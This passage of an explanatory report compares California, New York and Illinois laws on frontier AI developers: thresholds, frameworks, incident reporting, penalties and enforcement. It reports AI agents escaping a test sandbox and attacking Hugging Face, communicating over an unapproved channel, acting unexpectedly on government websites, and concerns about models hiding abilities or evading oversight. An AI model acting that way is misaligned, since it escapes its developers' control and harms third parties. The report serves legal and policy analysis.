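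It is also unclear which other operations count. The phrase "the original training run" suggests that abandoned runs and small experiments do not. A developer might also use 3 × 10^25 operations to have an existing model write training text for a new one, and the act does not specify whether those operations are part of the new model's training.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, raises a related problem. A small model trained with 10^25 operations would most likely fall below the threshold, even if the larger one took 5 × 10^26. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the larger model, but it would not have to report deaths that involved only the small one.

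### What the revenue test measures

Revenue measures what a company can afford and has little to do with how dangerous its model is. In July 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that a $100 million revenue threshold would "avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the threshold was $500 million, one of the changes that the committee attributed to opponents' concerns. The later amendments also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

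The test produces odd results for companies that spend much more than they earn. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing, and it would not be a large frontier developer. The same laboratory would qualify if a supermarket chain controlled it, because the chain's revenue would count. The result could depend heavily on the meaning of "control", which the act does not define. An investor with a minority stake and a large cloud-computing contract probably does not control the laboratory, so the investor's revenue would not count.

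The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If a developer earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it has only the lighter duties throughout 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028.

### New York, Illinois and SB 3444

| Text | Compute | Money | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in group revenue, for the heavier duties | General-purpose |
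| RAISE Act as passed | More than 10^26 operations, or distillation from a frontier model | Over $100 million spent on computing in total; at least $5 million for a distilled model | Large and distilled models |
| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | General-purpose |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | General-purpose |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | More than 10^26 operations, or over $100 million in compute cost | No revenue test | Any AI model |

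*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes New York's earlier tests, which measured what a developer spent. Those tests would have covered the laboratory with $5 billion and no customers, but the amendment exempts it from the heavier duties. The amendment also leaves out distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These changes matter because a company can distil a dangerous ability into a model that costs little to run.

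New York exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption. Illinois has none either. This difference would affect only a university that could pay for a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The New York exemption would not cover a university in Massachusetts that offered its model to New Yorkers.

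New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement of who owns them. Under the New York State Senate text, a private company must name everyone who holds at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must name only owners of 50% or more, so a listed company with no shareholder that large may have nobody to name. Companies must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes materially. A developer that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

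The filings should help officials apply the revenue test, since they may reveal which other companies belong to the developer's group, but they do not make the owners liable. Both states must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, which should be the first official record of whom these laws cover. California keeps no such list.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have applied more widely. It covered any "artificial intelligence model", so a costly system that only drove cars could have qualified. A model had to meet only one of two tests, 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing costs. The two thresholds coincide when 10^18 operations cost $1. At $2, a model would reach $100 million after 5 × 10^25 operations, half the compute threshold. At 50 cents, it would reach 10^26 operations after only $50 million.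 As computing gets cheaper, the cost test therefore adds fewer models to those the compute test already covers.

A wide definition would require paperwork from more developers under California's SB 53, but under Illinois's SB 3444 it would have protected more of them from liability. A start-up whose model fell below both thresholds could not have claimed that protection, so it would have been more exposed than the largest companies, which could have.

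### Deployers, users and makers of narrow systems

Companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same is true under the California and Illinois definitions, because both depend on training. A cloud company that only rents out the computers for a training run is not a frontier developer either. Victims may still be able to sue deployers and users under ordinary law.

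A company that buys a finished frontier model without buying its developer also seems to avoid the developer's duties, because it has not trained a model. If it buys the developer, the developer keeps its duties and the buyer's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

The three enacted laws do not cover makers of specialised systems, however much computing power they use. A frontier model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many distinct tasks. Software that only steers vehicles or calculates drug doses does not meet this definition, so a faulty update that made a thousand cars crash would create no duty under SB 53. If a carmaker built its software on a frontier model, SB 53 would still apply to the model's developer but not to the carmaker.

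### Foreign and open-weight developers

None of the enacted laws exempts developers based abroad. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. That is a reasonable reading of New York's scope clause, which covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState suggests that this clause could protect the law against a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how much a state may burden interstate trade. California's SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so a foreign developer could more easily argue that the state is regulating conduct elsewhere.

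Revenue from anywhere in the world counts, so a laboratory inside a big foreign technology group would easily meet the revenue threshold. An attorney general can sue a company with no staff or assets in the United States, but may never collect the fine.

The laws also don't exempt open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters so that others can run and modify them. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, which is almost exactly what an open-weight release does. A company that releases a frontier model this way must publish the same transparency report as a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

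The duties are hard to apply after the release. A developer must report the incidents it discovers, but it cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers. If someone removes the safeguards and the altered model contributes to 60 deaths, it is unclear whether the incident still concerns one of the developer's own frontier models. The person who removed them would probably not be a frontier developer, for the same reason as Birch. Removing safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model.

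### Does compute still identify the dangerous models?

The Legislature wanted the act to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to its findings. Legislators also warned that those smaller companies' models may become dangerous. How soon that could happen depends on how cheaply a company can reproduce abilities that once required a frontier training run.

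The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early test. Its V3 model, which it released with open weights at the end of 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

Training DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing that the threshold requires. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. The extra training for R1 would have had to use about 29 times as much computing as training V3 did to bring R1 over the threshold.

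R1 shows that a developer can get close to the frontier in some fields with far less computing than the 10^26 operations the law requires for coverage, and then give the model away. This doesn't establish that a model below that threshold can help kill more than 50 people, because mathematics scores are weak evidence of whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen.

The problem grows with time if models become dangerous at a particular level of ability. Suppose reaching that level took 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and better methods halve the requirement each year. A developer could then reach it with 8 × 10^25 operations in 2026, which is below SB 53's threshold, and would have no duties under the law. A defender of the threshold could answer that frontier companies will have encountered the danger first, so their reports will give the state some warning. That warning is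 useful only if the state can act on it before developers below the threshold reach the same level.

The threshold can also be too broad. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) observes that more models could cross it as computing improves and investment continues, which would bring in developers the act was not designed for. The projections of more than 200 such models by 2030 support this. The revenue test reduces the problem, because small companies that cross the threshold take on only the lighter duties, but it does not address dangerous models below the threshold.

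Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, reported that the experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 recommended that the state consider not only a model's size but also evaluations of its risk and its "downstream footprint", roughly how widely people use it. A test based on evaluations would track danger more closely, but a company could not know whether the law applied until it had built and tested the model, and the company would often do the testing itself. Compute is easier to predict, but outsiders cannot readily check it because the transparency report that SB 53 requires need not state how many operations it took to develop the model.

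### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider, among other things, thresholds in federal law and international standards (the European Union's threshold is a tenth of California's), the views of industry, academics and the open-source community, and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. It must also prefer simple definitions that let a company know early whether they apply to it. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026.

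The first report does not appear to be public yet. In August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed the January deadline but no filing.

Orrick presents the review as the way to keep the thresholds up to date with the technology. This is optimistic, since the department can only recommend changes, and the thresholds of 10^26 and $500 million stay in force unless the Legislature acts. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the Legislature removed that power before passing the act.

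The review's terms also limit what it can fix. The department must aim to define "frontier model" so that it covers models at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" so that it covers companies with ample resources. It could recommend raising the compute threshold as the frontier moves, but the act would then stop covering older and cheaper models. The Legislature warned about those models in its findings, and covering them would probably take a separate law.

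Newsom's expert panel made recommendations in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists an emergency shutdown power, licences for auditors and a 48-hour limit for reporting incidents, but mentions no change to the compute or revenue thresholds. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, but that figure would not show whether a particular model had crossed 10^26 operations.

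## What must a company do under the enacted laws, and what does it face after people die?

A large frontier developer must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid misleading anyone about the danger. If it does all of this and its model still contributes to 60 deaths, it owes the state nothing under any of the three laws. If it breaks a duty, it can owe up to $1 million per violation, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois.

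### Duties before anyone is hurt

All three laws center on the frontier AI framework. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include the capability level at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, safeguards for models that reach that level, security of unreleased model weights, use of outside assessors, and response to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. New York and Illinois list the same ten subjects, and New York requires the description to be "in detail".

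The laws only require a company to describe its approach to safeguards, and none sets a minimum standard for them. A developer could write that it will release any model unless tests show that an untrained person could make a pathogen with it in a weekend, and that would count as a threshold. An attorney general might argue that such a weak framework is not a "compliant document", but the acts contain no test of whether a company's approach is good.

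A developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, so publishing the framework makes its voluntary promises legally binding. The developer must review the framework every year but can still change it, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could relax a threshold on 10 February 2027, release a model the next day that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish the change on 12 March. The ban on misleading statements makes this risky, because the old framework would still be on the company's website when the model came out.

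A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's risk summaries must also cover the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. The company can put all this in a system card, the document that companies usually publish with a model. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information removed and explain why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an attorney general could demand it in a lawsuit.

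Large developers' summaries of risks from internal use are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

For large developers, the ban on false statements also covers claims about following the framework. The ban exempts a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that honestly but carelessly overstated its safeguards could still have broken the law.

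California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists. In California, an employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois relies on its existing Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to cover these reports, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. New York's RAISE Act as amended has no whistleblower clause, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

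### Deadlines, enforcers and rights to sue

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
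| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Can victims sue under the act? | No | No | No |
| Can whistleblowers sue? | Yes, under the act | Only under general law | Under the amended Whistleblower Act |

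The deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that strongly suspects its model was involved might claim that it has not yet discovered the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which makes delay harder to justify. New York's deadline starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or has a reasonable belief that one has. The sensible reading is that the earlier of the two counts, since the reasonable-belief test would otherwise have no effect.

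The 24-hour rule applies only if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that the harm has already happened, so the rule applies mostly to continuing danger, such as an escaped AI agent that has killed one person and might kill more.

An attorney general needs to learn of a violation before suing over it. In Illinois, incident reports go directly to the attorney general. Under the New York State Senate text, the state's regulator must consider passing them on but decides whether to do so. California's Office of Emergency Services may send reports to other state agencies but does not have to.

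### Who needs an outside audit?

New York does not require an audit. Some summaries of its law suggest otherwise, but they may be describing an older draft. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its transparency reports must state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company could presumably meet the second duty by reporting that none were. The provision that lets the regulator make rules mentions additional reporting and publication requirements but not audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that advocates had pushed for audits, but the idea did not make it into either of the earlier laws.

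Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

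The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Since the company could hire its first auditor late in 2028, the first published audits may not appear until 2029.

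The audit tests whether a company complies with its framework and the related disclosure duties, so a company that faithfully follows a lax framework should pass. The Illinois General Assembly's text also limits the audit to the requirements of "this Section", which contains those duties but not the duty to report incidents. An auditor who found that the company had hidden a death would have no clear place under the statute to record it, except perhaps as a failure of internal controls or of the framework's own incident procedures.

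### Sixty deaths on 1 March 2027

Suppose a company called Cedar, with $3 billion in revenue in 2026, releases a frontier model on 1 February 2027 and offers it throughout the United States. The model gives a small group expert-level help in making a nerve agent. On 1 March the group releases the agent in a convention centre in Columbus, Ohio, and 60 people die. At 9 a.m. on 3 March, after the police name a suspect, Cedar's staff find his conversations with the model.

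The deaths meet the definition in all three laws. The reporting duties depend on the model and its developer, not on where the victims were, so it does not matter that the deaths happened in Ohio, which has no such law.

The deadlines run from Cedar's discovery on 3 March, not from the attack. Cedar must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 6 March and to California by 18 March. If the suspect's messages suggest that the group has more of the nerve agent, Cedar must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the FBI or the Ohio police, by 9 a.m. on 4 March.

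The reports must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and describe it in a "short and plain statement". Cedar does not have to include the conversations, explain why its safeguards failed or promise any changes. The acts do not require it to tell the victims' families or the public. The reports are confidential, so the first official public mention of the attack would probably be an anonymised entry in the summaries that California and New York publish in January 2028.

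Cedar can also keep selling the model, because none of the three acts authorizes anyone to order it off the market. If Cedar's own framework promises to suspend a model after this kind of attack, breaking that promise would be a violation. A promise only to "review" the model would not require Cedar to suspend it.

How much Cedar owes the states depends on its conduct. In the table, each failure is assumed to count as one violation, and a second failure in the same case as a "subsequent" one.

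| Cedar's conduct | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed its framework and every other duty | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reported the incident a month late | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Skipped a weapons test that its framework required | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Probably $0 before 2028 |
| Skipped the test, claimed to have run it, and never reported the attack | Up to $3 million | Up to $7 million | Up to $4 million |

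Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, so Cedar would argue that it had no duty to follow one there in 2027. The state's attorney general could reply that the penalty clause covers any failure by a developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and that Cedar already had one for California. Cedar's argument is better, since a penalty clause normally enforces duties that other parts of the act create. The bans on false statements and concealment are not delayed until 2028.

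None of the three acts defines "violation." An attorney general might claim a separate violation for each day a report was late, or for each step of the framework that Cedar skipped. The daily theory is weak in New York and Illinois because both laws impose a $1,000 daily penalty for failing to file the separate statement of ownership. Their drafters knew how to write a daily penalty and did not write one for late reports.

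The first row applies even if Cedar ran every test its framework called for and the model passed because the tests were too easy. The families could still sue for negligence, and in the last row the broken framework might help them prove it.

### The penalty and the loss

The US Department of Transportation uses a "value of a statistical life" to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what a particular person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which was the department's value for 2024. The 2027 figure would be somewhat higher because the department regularly updates it for prices and incomes.

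For 60 deaths, the loss is

60 × $13.7 million = $822 million,

before counting the injured. California's maximum for one violation is about 0.12% of that. Even the worst row of the table, $14 million across three states, comes to 1.7%. To reach $822 million, California would have to prove 822 violations at the maximum and New York 275.

The penalty is not a price for the deaths, but the comparison helps in judging whether the penalty alone gives a company enough reason to be careful. Suppose further testing would cost Cedar $10 million and cut the chance of such an attack from 3% to 1%. Society should want the testing, since it avoids an expected loss of

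0.02 × $822 million = $16.4 million.

If Cedar expected to pay the full $14 million after every attack, the testing would reduce its expected penalties by only $280,000, or by nothing if its framework never promised the testing. A company that considered only penalties would therefore not run the tests.

Late changes to SB 53 reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and New York also removed stronger penalties from its law. At $10 million per violation, California's total in the last row would have been $30 million, still less than 4% of the loss.

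### Enforcement so far

Of the three laws, only SB 53 has been in force long enough to test, and no court appears to have imposed a penalty under it by December 2026. No incident report has become public either, but developers may have filed some through the confidential channel that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes.

The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks of California's law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without certain safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that category. The group argued that the framework therefore required extra protection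 against misaligned behaviour, such as the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only if high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said its tests had not shown this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

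The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing a document that the regulated company writes. OpenAI could interpret its own sentence at release and argue that it had complied all along. But if the safety report changed what the framework required, SB 53 obliged the company to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action over the release appears to have followed.

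The incidents of summer 2026 tested the reporting rule. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that OpenAI attributed it to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Nobody died, but the incident resembled what legislators had meant by "loss of control".

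At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public instead learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called this gap in the law a mistake.

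Snow was probably right about the text. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nothing suggests more than $1 billion in property damage. The best argument against him concerns deception, which counts even if no one is harmed. The agents had communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and their test was about hacking, not designed to provoke deception. But exploiting a software flaw to get out of a test environment is not obviously a "deceptive technique" against the developer. The state would also have had to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

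An earlier draft of SB 53 would have come closer to covering the attack, because it made a loss of control reportable if it damaged property. New York's and Illinois's laws would not have helped even if they had been in force, because they use California's definition. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

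An incident that nobody has to report can still involve a violation. OpenAI's framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including models that circumvent oversight, and the company could be punished for failing to do what it promised there even though nobody was hurt. On 4 August the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), writing to OpenAI on behalf of several states, alleged that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. If OpenAI promised such a check in its framework, the alleged failure would be a breach.

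California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI had by then also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A spokesperson told CBS that the company had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations.

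On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office claims that this conduct was a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably threatened the community's safety or comfort, and that it violated the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

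Neither claim requires a minimum number of victims. The unfair-practices law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but it also lets a court order a company to change its conduct, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. California's most important case about a dangerous frontier model rests at least partly on laws much older than frontier models. If the case succeeds, attorneys general may find these general laws more useful than the new statutes for stopping a dangerous practice.

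### Can disclosure prevent deaths?

Supporters of these laws rely more on safeguards and public disclosure than on fines. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, said its purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. On this view, a company that must publish its tests is less likely to skip them. Its rivals can copy good methods, and its employees can compare what it does with what it promised. Customers and investors may also punish a broken promise more severely than the state can.

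The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support. Within days of the release, a small group outside OpenAI identified an alleged breach by comparing the company's public framework with its public safety report, which it could not have done without those documents. However, OpenAI had voluntarily published both kinds of document before SB 53, when a breach might have embarrassed the company. The law made such a breach a possible legal violation as well.

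Incident reports could also prevent deaths by warning officials of a danger before it recurs elsewhere. Confidentiality helps because a company will report more readily if its rivals and the victims' lawyers cannot request the file. But the state receives that warning only if the definition of an incident covers near misses, and the Hugging Face attack showed that it mostly does not. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from incidents in which nobody was hurt, and the state loses much of that benefit if companies usually have to report only after an injury.

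The fines also do little to deter concealment. If admitting its model's role would raise Cedar's chance of losing an $822 million case by just one percentage point, the admission would add about $8 million to its expected damages, more than the maximum fine for staying silent in all three states. Cedar has stronger reasons to report, because a discovered cover-up would hurt it far more than the $1 million penalty, both in court and in public, and whistleblowers make discovery more likely.

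Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. Higher fines would not raise that floor, and they might weaken the plans. A developer pays only when it breaks its own promises, so a larger fine makes every specific promise riskier to publish. A company's lawyers would have good reason to replace "we will run these four tests before release" with "we will conduct appropriate testing". The case for higher penalties is therefore much stronger if the state also sets minimum standards for what a plan must promise.

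The California Legislature seems to have understood that disclosure has limits. Its findings state that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but SB 53 does not make a lack of due care a violation.

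## Which bills would have made developers liable for mass deaths, or excused them?

California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would have banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Their maximum penalties were at least ten times those in the current laws. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature change it, and the rewritten law does not contain the ban.

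Illinois SB 3444 would have excused a developer from liability for deaths it caused through ordinary carelessness, if the developer had published its safety documents. The bill never left committee.

None of the three bills would have given victims a new right to sue. Under the first two, the state attorney general would have enforced the rules, and families would have kept whatever negligence claims they already had. SB 3444 would have taken those claims away in the largest disasters.

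### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A company that fine-tuned one of these models would also have counted as a developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace any harm the model caused back to it, which would have helped victims prove causation,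 a difficult task.

The developer could not use or release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The ban did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation.

Compliance with the current laws depends mostly on whether a company kept its own promises, but SB 1047 would also have had courts judge whether those promises were good enough. Cedar, the imaginary developer whose model helped a group make a nerve agent, would owe California no penalty under SB 53 if it followed its framework, even if its tests were too easy. Under SB 1047, courts would have considered whether Cedar's protocol was inferior to those of companies with comparably powerful models. If Cedar's rivals had run harder tests that would have exposed the danger, the attorney general could have used them as evidence that Cedar was careless. Following its own protocol would have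 counted in Cedar's favour, but the bill called such considerations "relevant but not conclusive".

The shutdown requirement applied to training and to every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not to copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe when the developer would shut the model down, and the developer had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that depended on the model. No official could order a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

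The attorney general could seek a civil penalty only if a violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. One death was enough. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, that comes to just over $10 million and $30 million. If Cedar had spent $1 billion on computing, a first violation could have cost it

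0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million,

or about 12% of the $822 million loss from 60 deaths, and a hundred times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

The bill would also have let the attorney general recover damages, including punitive damages, but it did not specify whose losses they would cover or how the money would reach the families. It would have barred developers from using their terms of service to shift liability onto customers, and let courts make affiliated companies pay if the group had arranged its structure to avoid liability.

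SB 1047 would probably also have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which California's Office of Emergency Services judged not reportable under SB 53. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Such incidents included a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user". OpenAI could have disputed whether a break-in at one company increased the risk of mass casualties.

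### Deterrence, research and open weights

Under a duty of reasonable care, legislators don't need to know in advance which precautions will matter. A company that may have to defend its choices in court has a reason to run a useful new test as soon as one exists, even if no statute or framework mentions it. The duty also applies to the first disaster, before regulators have had a chance to learn from one.

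Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care for a frontier model. Courts can judge a carmaker against a century of accidents and engineering practice, but an AI developer in 2024 had little to go on except its competitors' protocols. Its lawyers might have told it to delay research or cancel a useful product because they couldn't predict how a jury would judge it. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto, arguing that the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened the state's position as a global hub.

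The bill posed little threat to research with small models, since it covered no model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch. It might instead have discouraged open-weight releases of the largest models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block dangerous requests or prevent others from removing the safeguards. To show that an open-weight release was reasonable, a developer would therefore often have had to show that the model was safe without those safeguards.

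The bill's wording left some doubt about how far this went. Read literally, it treated a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing safeguards can cost far less. But the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, explicitly including the removal of safeguards, so they could hardly have ignored the problem.

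This would have been a loss to outside researchers, who can study an open-weight model in ways that a company's paid service does not allow, and to small firms that build on free models. The bill's supporters could reply that the heavier burden was justified because open release is more dangerous, since a developer cannot recall weights after an attack. That reply is persuasive for a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. For a model without that ability, the bill would have required expensive evidence but should not have prevented the release.

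### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only approach might be justified. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

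He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The objection about settings is stronger for ordinary accidents than for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Whether a faulty model kills patients depends heavily on whether a hospital uses it to choose doses. But a general-purpose model has the same dangerous abilities in every setting, so a terrorist who wants help with a nerve agent can ask a chatbot that its developer sells for drafting emails.

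Newsom's first objection to the bill was that it left out small specialised models. Exactly a year after vetoing it, and after receiving his expert group's advice, he signed SB 53, which also leaves them out and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 made a larger change to developers' duties, replacing reasonable care with a requirement to publish and follow a plan. This suggests that the duties mattered more to the outcome than the veto message implied, though Newsom did not criticise the bill's penalties or its standard of care, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

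Senator Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In a statement from his office, he argued that the industry's voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left the most powerful AI companies under no binding restrictions from US policymakers. SB 53 later made some of those commitments enforceable.

### The RAISE Act before the governor's changes

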